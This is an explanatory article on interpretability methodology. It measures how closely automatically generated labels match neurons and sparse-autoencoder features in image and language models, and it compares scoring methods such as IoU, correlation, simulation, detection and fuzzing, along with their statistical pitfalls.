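In ten settings, the study paired every neuron with every candidate label, more than a million pairs in all, and calculated each score for each pair. A good score ranks the few correct pairs above the many incorrect ones. The study graded each ranking with AUPRC, which was also one of the scores being tested. A grade of 1 means that every correct pair ranked above every incorrect one, and random guessing gets close to 0.

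| Score under test | Average grade, ten settings | Grade on ImageNet with broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.884 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.876 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.809 | 0.861 |
| Sensitivity | 0.804 | 0.859 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 | 0.786 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.672 | 0.083 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.437 |

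The right-hand column comes from a single setting, in which the researchers added 400 broader categories to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, both as labels and as units. Without the broader categories, every score in the table gets at least 0.998. With them, positive predictive value drops to 0.083, because a neuron for one breed of dog fits "dog" as well as it fits the breed. A test with only clearly different labels would not reveal this weakness.

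The five scores that passed rank highest, but F1 and IoU are barely ahead of sensitivity and balanced accuracy, which failed a check. Correlation leads F1 by a wider margin. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the threshold F1 needs, because sorting activations into "active" and "inactive" discards information and no single threshold suits every neuron.

Cosine similarity is a risky choice despite its high grade. Adding 1 to every activation in the bird network lowered its grade in that setting from 0.90 to 0.04, while the grades of all other scores stayed the same. The added constant doesn't change the information a unit passes on, since the next layer can subtract it. The researchers recommend correlation instead because it subtracts the average automatically.

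### How many inputs does a score need?

A suitable formula can still give a poor estimate if the probing dataset contains too few relevant inputs. Yan and colleagues derive limits on the error for several scores. For a share calculated from m relevant inputs, the error stays below √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) with a probability of at least 1 − δ. What counts as relevant depends on the score. Applied to 10,000 inputs, with a unit active on 5 percent of them and a concept present in 0.1 percent, the formula gives these limits at 95 percent confidence:

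| Score | Relevant inputs | Error limit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all 10,000 | 1.4 |
| Positive predictive value | 500 that activate the unit | 6 |
| IoU | 500 to 510 with the unit active or the concept present | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 10 with the concept | 43 |

Accuracy is the easiest score to estimate but the least useful. A sensitivity of 60 percent measured on ten examples is very uncertain, and AUC is about as uncertain here.

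Choosing the best of many labels increases the possible error, because a wrong label may score well by luck. With 1,000 candidates, the worst-case error in positive predictive value grows from 6 to 10 points, and the top-scoring label could be as much as 21 points worse than the best one. Typical errors are smaller, but because the top-scoring label may still be wrong, Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of plausible labels. They resample the probing dataset 100 times, choose a label each time, and keep the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 choices.

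Human raters also make errors. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that online workers made errors about 13 percent of the time when judging whether a concept was present in a picture. If only 50 of 50,000 pictures showed the concept, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark 43 or 44 of them but also mark about 6,500 pictures that don't show it. Having three people check every picture would also cost about $600 for each unit and label.

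Their solution keeps the useful part of top-and-random sampling without the bias. They show raters more of the pictures on which the activation is high and an image model predicts the concept, then weight each picture to compensate for how likely they were to choose it. A random picture that contradicts the label therefore counts for much more than one of the many top pictures that support it. They also combine the ratings with the image model's estimate. This reduces the cost to $0.72, with an expected error of about 12 percent of the true correlation. Under this stricter test, labels from the best of five methods had an average correlation of only 0.19 with the neurons they described.

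Scores for individual units can also be unstable when the average looks steady. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored SAE features in two language models with a fresh random draw of activating examples. Almost none of the variation in simulation scores came from lasting differences between features. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

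### What the checks leave open

Oikarinen and colleagues present their checks as necessary but not sufficient. A score that fails them shouldn't be used alone, but one that passes can still mislead. No formula can distinguish two labels that have the same concept vector, such as "lung opacity" and "hospital markings" in a set of X-rays where the two always occur together. The evidence from units with known functions comes mostly from final layers, and hidden units may behave differently.

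The checks compare labels with each other but set no minimum score. If "pet" has a correlation of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, "pet" is the better label, but it may still be a bad one. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, turns the idea of damaging labels into a minimum requirement. The study compares neurons in a code-writing model on prompts where a word such as "for" begins a loop and on prompts where the same word has another role, such as part of a comment. It then shuffles the two groups of prompts many times. Wilam draws conclusions from the neurons only if the real difference is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones. This rules out patterns that chance could produce, which is a much lower standard than showing that a label is right.

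Oikarinen and colleagues consider it equally important to describe what a unit does to the network's output, which none of these scores measure. They suggest a good explanation may need one label for what activates the unit and another for its effect.

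## How closely do units match concepts in image networks?

An IoU or correlation of 0.6 between a unit and its label would be exceptional in an image network. The best examples in the first large survey reached an IoU of about 0.3, and the best of five labelling methods in a 2026 study averaged a correlation of about 0.2. The shortfall comes partly from the units and partly from how researchers measured them.

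### Network Dissection

A channel in an image network has an activation at every position in the image, so researchers can check where it is active as well as whether it is active. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared these positions with outlines of objects. Their method has six steps:

1. Collect images with labelled pixels. Their collection, Broden, merges five earlier ones and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but labels for textures and scenes cover the whole image.
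2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
3. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5 percent of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
4. Stretch the unit's activation map, which is coarser than the image, to the size of the image, and mark the pixels where it exceeds the threshold.
5. Calculate the IoU between the marked pixels and the pixels labelled with each concept. The counts cover the whole collection, except for images without any labels of the concept's type, such as texture.
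6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and call the unit a "detector" of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count how many different concepts have at least one detector.

An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is very lenient for most objects. If the unit's marked area and the concept each cover 0.5 percent of all pixels, an IoU of 0.04 means 7.7 percent of the marked area lies on the concept. That is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, but the other 92 percent of the marked area lies on something else.

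Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by pointing out that changing it alters how many units count as detectors but not the order of the networks. This is a good defence of their main use of the method, which was to compare networks, but it doesn't justify saying that a particular unit with an IoU of 0.05 for "airplane" detects airplanes.

### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. They used a version of AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise kinds of places. For an earlier study, three people had written short phrases describing the image patches that most activated each unit. According to Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, online workers first checked these phrases, and a unit counted as interpretable if they found its phrase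 valid. Workers then saw 15 images for each interpretable unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and either the human phrase or the Network Dissection label. They voted on whether the words described most of the patches, without knowing where the words came from.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
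| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 59 percent for layer 4 is the share of labels that workers accepted or, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, the average share of yes votes. It doesn't mean that the layer's units were active on 59 percent of the images that contain their concepts. A label needed to fit only most of the 15 images, all of which came from the unit's highest activations, so the test couldn't detect labels that were too broad or that failed at lower activations.

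The percentage also leaves out the units without a valid human phrase, which make up a third of layer 4. If workers accepted 59 percent of the labels for the other 258 units, then about 152 units, or 40 percent of the layer, had an accepted label.

Workers didn't accept even all the phrases that people wrote, so 82 percent is a fairer standard for layer 4 than 100 percent. Part of the remaining gap comes from Broden's vocabulary. In the first layer, where units respond mostly to colours and textures, its concepts could describe only a minority of the interpretable units. In layer 5, workers accepted 75 percent of the labels for object units but still only 39 percent of those for texture units, compared with 96 percent of the human phrases for texture units. In one case, Network Dissection chose "crosswalk" for a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

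### What happens when the units are mixed?

With 1,197 concepts available, a unit may match one by luck. Earlier work had also suggested that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer by applying a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a weighted combination of all 256. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it and leave the network's output unchanged.

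The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent when a full rotation replaced single units with random combinations of them. It would have stayed about the same if random combinations matched concepts as well as single units do. The drop grew with the size of the rotation. The number also fell in two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects, when Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each.

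The experiment is good evidence that training aligns some concepts with individual units and that the labels reflect something real. But the rotated layer, whose "units" were random mixtures of the original ones, still had detectors for a fifth as many concepts as the original layer. An IoU just above the 0.04 cut-off is therefore weak evidence that training has specialised a unit for its concept.

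Some of these mixtures looked convincing. One that matched "head" seemed highly consistent in the images that activated it most, and only the IoU over the whole collection showed that it was a worse match than the best single unit.

A network can perform well without units that match concepts. Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of a network that recognises places and retrained the upper ones, with and without a rotation between them. Accuracy was 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it.

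### Is the cut-off too low?

Freiesleben finds Network Dissection's story impressive but not its details. He objects that Bau and colleagues set the cut-off "surprisingly low" without explaining why, and that even the best examples they show have an IoU of no more than 0.3. In ResNet, the network they found most interpretable, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off of 0.04, and these cover about a quarter of the concepts in the collection. Up to 37 units in ResNet count as airplane detectors, so units and concepts don't match one-to-one.

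The IoU cut-off of 0.04 needed an explanation, especially because it is much stricter for some concepts than for others. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers about 9 percent of the pixels on average. Each unit's activation threshold marks only about 0.5 percent of pixels. Even if every marked pixel had the right colour, the IoU with an average colour would be about 0.5 / 9.1 = 0.055. No unit could reach 0.04 for a colour that covers more than 12.5 percent of the pixels. The same score can therefore mean a nearly perfect match for a colour and a very poor one for a small object.

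An IoU of 0.3 is a better match than it sounds. If the concept's regions and the unit's activations cover areas of the same size, 46 percent of each lies inside the other, though Freiesleben takes the score to mean that they match "only to 30%".

IoU also penalises a unit for imprecise outlines. Suppose a unit detects every object of some kind, but its activation map is so coarse that each marked area extends 8 pixels too far on every side. For a square object 128 pixels wide, the IoU is 128² / 144² = 0.79. For one 32 pixels wide it is 0.44, and for one 16 pixels wide it is 0.25. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021), which examines how networks encode body parts of different sizes, mentions that IoU over a whole collection penalises errors on small objects more and works less well when activation maps have a low resolution.

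A later study shows how much the strictness of the test matters. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, another network that classifies scenes. They raised the share of activations that counted to the top 1 percent and used a second network to outline 1,825 concepts, but kept the IoU cut-off at 0.04. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 93 different concepts. Unit 150 became an airplane detector, with an IoU of 0.09, although the network's training data had no airplane labels.

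They then tested whether unit 150 could distinguish pictures of airplanes from other pictures, without considering outlines. They used photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object and which the network had not seen in training, and scored each picture by the unit's highest activation anywhere in it. With a suitable threshold, the unit's balanced accuracy was 85.6 percent. Its activation is much better at indicating whether a picture contains an airplane than at marking the airplane's outline.

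The unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent overstates how reliably it identifies airplanes, though, because only two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are airplanes. If the unit made errors equally often on pictures with and without an airplane, only about one in 85 of the ImageNet pictures that activated it would show one. The unit is still of some use for finding airplanes, despite its IoU of 0.09, but its activation isn't reliable enough to identify them.

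### Can a longer label raise the score?

Researchers still use much of the 2017 procedure. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) describe a family of methods that keep the IoU, and commonly the 0.5 percent threshold, but let a label combine several concepts, as in "(cat OR car) AND white". Such a label can fit a unit that no single word describes.

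There are far too many combinations to test them all, so most studies use beam search, which builds the label one concept at a time and keeps only the few best partial labels at each stage. This can discard a partial label that would have led to the best combination. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best combination under the usual restrictions on the form of a label. Where concepts overlap in the images, they found that 10 to 40 percent of the labels from beam search were not the best available. A low IoU for one of these labels may therefore be partly due to the search. Even finding the label with the highest IoU does not show how well that label describes activations below the threshold.

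### Testing labels on ordinary images

The top 0.5 percent of activations are a small part of what a unit does. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026) measures how well labels describe the whole range of activations. It is the final version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, with more ratings and new results. It uses correlation, the score with the best record in the sanity checks.

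The researchers took 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. Five methods each generated a label for every neuron, giving 1,000 neuron-label pairs. For each pair, three online workers looked at each of 180 pictures and selected those that showed the concept. Each judgement cost $0.004, for a total of $2.16 per pair and $2,160 for all pairs.

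Network Dissection was not among the five, but the researchers tested it in a preliminary round that replaced the workers with SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits a picture. Its labels had an average correlation of 0.12 on ResNet-50 and 0.03 on ViT-B-16, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 for the best method. Letting a label combine three concepts raised the scores only to 0.14 and 0.05.

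These networks are an unfavourable test for Network Dissection. Many of their late neurons respond to particular animal species, which Broden has no labels for. The transformer's neurons also give a single number for the whole picture, so there is no activation map to compare with an outline. Oikarinen and colleagues expect that Network Dissection might do better on lower layers or on networks that recognise places.

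#### Why careless ratings matter so much

Workers who are right most of the time can still ruin the measurement if the concept is rare. In the earlier example, where the concept appears in 50 of 50,000 pictures, a worker with a 13 percent error rate wrongly marks about 6,500 pictures as showing the concept, so fewer than one in 100 of the marked pictures actually shows it.

Suppose a neuron is active on exactly those 50 pictures, so its true correlation with the label is 1. Its correlation with this worker's marks would be only 0.07. A majority vote of three such workers would reduce the false marks to about 2,300 and raise the correlation to 0.14.

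*Beyond Top Activations* revises the error rate to about 23 percent. At that rate, a majority vote of three workers leaves about 6,700 false marks, and the perfect neuron is back at 0.07. Some of these errors may come from ambiguous pictures or mistakes in the ImageNet labels used as correct answers, but much of the problem seems to be the workers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, workers scored 0.40 on the ten neurons used to estimate the error rate, while three of the researchers scored 0.77 when rating pictures for the same neurons.

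Besides showing workers more of the informative pictures, the researchers replace the majority vote with a probability that the concept is present, calculated from the votes, the error rate and an initial estimate of that probability. With an initial estimate of 5 percent and an error rate of 23 percent, three yes votes out of three give a probability of 66 percent. Two out of three give only 15 percent, although a majority vote would record the concept as present. In another version, SigLIP supplies a separate initial estimate for each picture.

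#### How well the labels did

The table gives the average correlation between neurons and their labels. The first three columns of figures combine the workers' votes with SigLIP's estimates, and the last uses the same 5 percent estimate for every picture.

| Method | How it chooses a label | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | Both | Both, without SigLIP's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | fits concepts to the full range of activations | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
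| CLIP-Dissect | compares activations with an image-and-text model's scores | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | picks the concept with the highest AUC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | has a language model run experiments on the neuron | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| DnD | has a language model summarise captions of top images | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Linear Explanations can combine several concepts, but here the researchers limited it to one. They think the method did best because it was the only one designed to explain all of a neuron's activations. MAIA and DnD focus on the highest activations, which tends to make their labels too specific. The quality of their labels also varies more from neuron to neuron.

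The size of Linear Explanations' lead is uncertain because the version in the study uses SigLIP to decide which pictures show a concept, and a different version of SigLIP helped to correct the ratings. Without SigLIP's estimates, Linear Explanations still comes first on both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 0.07 to 0.02, and on ViT-B-16 a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

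The scores are also uncertain, since the choice of initial estimate nearly halves the top one. But even 0.21 is low. In the earlier example, where the neuron is active on 5 percent of inputs and the concept is present in 5 percent, a correlation of 0.21 would mean that the neuron is active on about a quarter of the inputs with the concept, and that the concept is present in about a quarter of the inputs that activate the neuron. A 60 percent match in that example had a correlation of 0.58.

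A few neurons match concepts much better than average. Several in ViT-B-16 had correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to be active only on Alpine ibex and mountain goats. The researchers saw no very high scores in ResNet-50. They suspect that its neurons are active more often and on more unrelated things. One neuron, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates.

Labels with low correlations can still help people find useful neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues took the classes from three other image datasets, chose the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest in meaning to each class, and measured how well its activation identified pictures of that class. With labels from Linear Explanations, the average AUC was 0.79 on CIFAR-10, 0.75 on CIFAR-100 and 0.73 on Places365, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The methods with the highest correlations also tended to find the best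 neurons.

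## How closely do units match labels in language models?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the highest-scoring labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL and measured an average F1 of 0.56, which is close to a 60 percent match. Labels for SAE features have since improved, but it is hard to tell by how much because researchers have also changed the tests.

### Labels written by GPT-4

Network Dissection relied on images in which people had marked the concepts. No comparable collection of text covers everything a language model might respond to, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to write labels and to test them. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, in three steps:

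1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate the neuron, along with the activations, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 reads the label and a set of passages without activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The correlation between the predicted and real activations becomes the label's simulation score.

Guessing would score about 0 and perfect predictions 1. OpenAI's announcement of the same title counts over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues count about 1,700. Both counts are less than 0.6 percent of the neurons. OpenAI says that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, that people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did, and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

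A low simulation score doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because GPT-4 may have failed to apply a good one. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in their survey of such methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that a high score may come more from the predicting model's own skill at spotting patterns than from the label.

### An audit of the best labels

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They measured sensitivity on sentences built around 20 words or phrases that GPT-3.5 listed for each label, and positive predictive value on passages that activated the neuron. They counted a neuron as active at any activation above zero. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 percent valid, and left out the faulty and ambiguous ones.

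On average, the neurons were inactive on more than a third of the examples of their labelled concept (sensitivity 0.64), and half of the examples that activated them did not match the label (positive predictive value 0.50). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", was inactive on "magenta".

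The average F1 of 0.56 is still far above the 0.00 scored by labels paired with neurons at random. But that average comes from the best of more than 300,000 labels, and Huang and colleagues concluded that it would be "risky to depend on these explanations for downstream tasks". They found that groups of neurons with similar labels fit somewhat better, and that changing single neurons gave little evidence that the model uses them for the concepts in their labels.

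GPT-4's own simulation scores did not help identify the more accurate labels among the 300. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, where 0 means no relationship. However, all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. The result doesn't rule out that simulation scores can separate good labels from very bad ones.

Huang and colleagues use an example to show how top-and-random sampling can give a faulty label a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score comes from ten passages, the five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. The mistake can show up only if at least one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. Otherwise, the label can score a perfect 1. In Huang and colleagues'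 test, about half of the examples written for the label would contain "2001", so the measured sensitivity would be about 50 percent.

Some errors also depend on how one reads the label. For instance, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to", which leaves unclear what the concept includes.

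### Detection and fuzzing

A single SAE can have over 100,000 features, and simulating them all takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues proposed tests that need less compute. They argue that an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a label should mainly predict whether the feature is active rather than its exact activation.

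In their procedure, the language model Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 short passages that activate a feature and writes a label. A language model then acts as the scorer in two tests:

- In detection, the scorer reads the label and five passages at a time, and decides for each passage whether it fits the label.
- In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether all the marked words fit the label. In some passages they are the words that activated the feature, and in others they are not.

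For the label "positions in American football", a passage about a team's tight end would count as a match in detection. In fuzzing, it would count as a match if "tight end" were marked, but not if "about" were marked.

The test uses 100 passages that activate each feature and 100 that don't. The activating passages include ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, from weakest to strongest. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gets about 50 percent. The table gives the median score for several kinds of unit in two language models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The neuron scores come from a version that counts only the 32 most active neurons on each token.

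| Units | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features with randomly assigned labels | 51% | 51% |
| Features of an untrained, random SAE | 54% | 55% |
| Llama neurons | 53% | 55% |
| Gemma neurons | 59% | 62% |
| Gemma SAE with 16,000 features | 70% | 73% |
| Gemma SAE with 131,000 features | 74% | 76% |
| Llama SAE with 262,000 features | 83% | 81% |

Guessing would score 50 percent in detection, so a score of 74 percent is about halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and 60 percent is only a fifth of the way. A score of 60 percent is typical of Gemma neurons, which SAEs were supposed to improve on. In the Gemma SAE with 131,000 features, a quarter of the labels scored 63 percent or less in detection, and a quarter scored 85 percent or more.

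Trained SAEs may have a smaller advantage over random ones than the table suggests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for SAEs with some parts kept random, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

The two tests can give very different scores for the same label. One Gemma feature is active on verbs in phrases such as "this is needed", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 90 percent in fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise the right verbs once they were marked. It scored 43 percent in detection, worse than guessing, because such verbs appear in all kinds of sentences and the label doesn't specify which ones activate the feature.

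A label's score also depends on the passages used to write it. When Llama was given only the passages with the highest activations for one feature, it wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which scored 74 percent in detection. When it was given passages from the whole range of activations, its label also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 93 percent. For another feature, using the whole range lowered the score from 89 percent, for a label about food, to 54 percent, for a vague label about prepositions and articles.

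### Labels that are too broad

Paulo and colleagues expected detection to reveal both kinds of error because it includes passages that don't activate the feature. But detection is a form of balanced accuracy that treats the feature's activation as the correct answer, and scores of that form failed Oikarinen and colleagues' check for labels that are too broad. If a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and its label fits those passages and an equal number of others, a scorer that applied the label perfectly would still average 99.95 percent in detection.

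Paulo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. If a feature is active on a word only in certain contexts, random passages will rarely contain that word in other contexts. They suggest choosing passages that activate similar features instead.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test labels on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. A label that is too broad will fit many of these sentences. They also refine labels over several rounds and divide them into components, so that one label can describe a feature with several meanings. Both changes improved the labels, and the stricter test exposed biases in existing methods. OpenAI had already found in 2023 that GPT-4's scores rose when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels accordingly.

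A broad label may also fail to distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes a set of annotations in which 101 features share the label "plural nouns". That label could get a high detection score for all 101 without showing how they differ. The paper proposes a further test, in which the scorer has to use a feature's label to distinguish that feature from the ones whose activations overlap most with its own.

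*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, uses such tests to grade the evidence for a label. It rates evidence as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and moderate if the label predicts which new examples activate the feature and which don't. Stronger evidence requires difficult negative examples and a label that distinguishes the feature from similar ones. By this standard, an ordinary detection score is moderate evidence at best. It may be weaker, because *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a rule that never reads the label reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on one set of test items, compared with 0.838 for language-model scorers.

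### Newer ways of writing labels

Poor labels may be the problem, so Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, tested whether a more thorough investigator would write better ones for features of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model. They first examined 50 labels from Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, and judged that 19 (38 percent) failed at least one of their criteria. Only two of the 19 were factually wrong. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the feature's inputs when its effect on the output was more informative, and three were unclear or too long.

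They then built an AI agent that could form hypotheses about a feature, write test sentences and revise its label. They also asked interpretability researchers to write labels with similar tools. The average scores on 27 features were as follows, with guessing at about 50 percent:

| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% |

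The human labels tried to cover weak activations and exceptions, and the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, seemed to have trouble applying them, so Parkhamchuk and Payne don't conclude that the researchers misunderstood the features. For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5 percent in detection. The human label, which also included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 percent. With only 27 features, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an accurate label can score near 60 percent because it is hard to apply. In Paulo and colleagues' study, labels written by people scored 74 percent in detection, the same as Llama's.

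He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used a test that doesn't need a scorer to apply the label. A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the researchers measure how many of them activate the feature. This is close to sensitivity, and so is better suited to catching labels that are too broad. Each feature is active on very little text, so a random label should score close to 0. The researchers tested features from two layers in each of three language models:

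| Source of the labels | Lowest of six layers | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels, by GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 38% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 54% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 56% | 43% |
| SAEExplainer | 27% | 58% | 49% |

Neuronpedia is a website where researchers look up SAE features and their labels. Its default label for one feature covers web development and programming instructions in general, but a text about HTML that fit this label did not activate the feature. For the same feature, SAEExplainer produced a label about the programming language Dart. A text written from that label produced an activation of 136, above the previous recorded high of 81.

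SAEExplainer is a language model trained to label features. It wrote several labels for each feature, and the researchers rewarded those whose texts produced the highest activations. Its lead therefore comes partly from training on a very similar test. This reward could also favour labels that describe only a feature's strongest activations, and this test wouldn't detect that.

A third approach is to compare new labels with existing ones. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to write a label directly from a feature's direction in the network, without seeing any text that activates the feature. A second model judged whether each new label agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. In the best configuration, 52.3, 80.5 and 56.1 percent of labels agreed on three sets of features. Before training, the same model's labels agreed 1.2 to 2.5 percent of the time,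 which is a reasonable estimate of the rate expected from guessing.

Meng and colleagues stress that these percentages don't measure how many labels are correct. The Neuronpedia labels used for comparison can be wrong, and a new label may be better. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer labels it "forever", the word on which all its strongest activations occur. The test sets also leave out features whose top examples share no clear pattern, and these are probably the hardest to label.

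### How much have labels improved since 2023?

Studies that compared older and newer approaches on the same test provide the best evidence of progress. Moving from neurons to SAE features raised the median detection score from 59 to 74 percent in Gemma and from 53 to 83 percent in Llama. In He and colleagues' test, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the label writer also raised the average share of texts that activated the feature, from 27 percent to just over 40 percent. The choice of label writer made less difference in detection, where labels by the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 70 percent and those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75 percent.

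None of these comparisons includes the GPT-2 XL labels from 2023. The figure most comparable to Huang and colleagues' sensitivity of 64 percent is He and colleagues' 27 to 58 percent, because both teams had a language model write examples of the label, then checked whether the unit was active. The lower range doesn't mean that labels have become worse, because Huang and colleagues tested only labels in the top 0.6 percent, on a different kind of unit in a much older model.

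Scores with the same name can also be impossible to compare. The median simulation score in Paulo and colleagues' study was about 0.3, even for labels written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, the average simulation score for SAE features in Pythia-160M, a small research model, ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the collection of text. The two studies used different models, SAEs, scorers and methods of choosing passages, so the higher scores don't show that the labels were better. Their detection scores also measure different things. Paulo and colleagues report the share of correct answers across weak and strong activations, while van der Ben and colleagues report an AUC based on the strongest ones. Random guessing would give 50 percent on both measures, but scores above that level aren't equivalent.

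Even within one study, small differences in score between SAEs mean little. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the type of SAE affected scores less than the combined effect of the choice of text, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the label and the label's wording. Detection was the most stable of the four scores they tested. Fuzzing was unreliable, and a feature's score often changed when they reworded its label. This is a reason for caution about fuzzing, although it agreed best with human ratings of labels in Paulo and colleagues' study.

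A reported figure of 60 percent can therefore be poor or excellent, depending on the test:

| Test | Guessing scores | A score of 60 percent would be |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation score (as a correlation of 0.60) | 0 | twice the median in Paulo and colleagues' study, but ordinary in van der Ben and colleagues' |
| Detection or fuzzing | 50% | typical of Gemma neurons and well below most SAE features |
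| Share of texts written from the label that activate the feature | close to 0% | higher than any method reached in He and colleagues' study |
| Agreement with an existing label | 1 to 3% | higher than SAEVerbalizer reached on two of its three main test sets |

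## What can make a measured rate misleading?

Calling 50 percent the guessing rate assumes that only the label can help a scorer find the right answers. In some popular tests, other clues help too, so a label can score high without being good. Even a fair test gives an unreliable rate if it uses too few examples, if researchers pick the best of many labels, or if the test data differ from the data a reader has in mind.

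### A test that needs no label

Fuzzing asks a scorer whether the marked words in a passage fit a label. Chen, in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined how the software behind Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs places those marks. A typical run has 20 passages that activate a feature and five that don't, and the software treats them differently:

- In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the passage's highest.
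- A non-activating passage has no such tokens, so the software marks n tokens at random. To set n, it counts the tokens with any activation at all in each activating passage, takes the average and rounds up.

More tokens have some activation than reach 30 percent of the highest activation, so non-activating passages have more marks, an average of 3.6, compared with 1.9 in activating passages.

Chen tested a rule that ignores the label and the words and answers "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from n. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969 on 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The language models that had scored the same runs using the labels reached 0.838.

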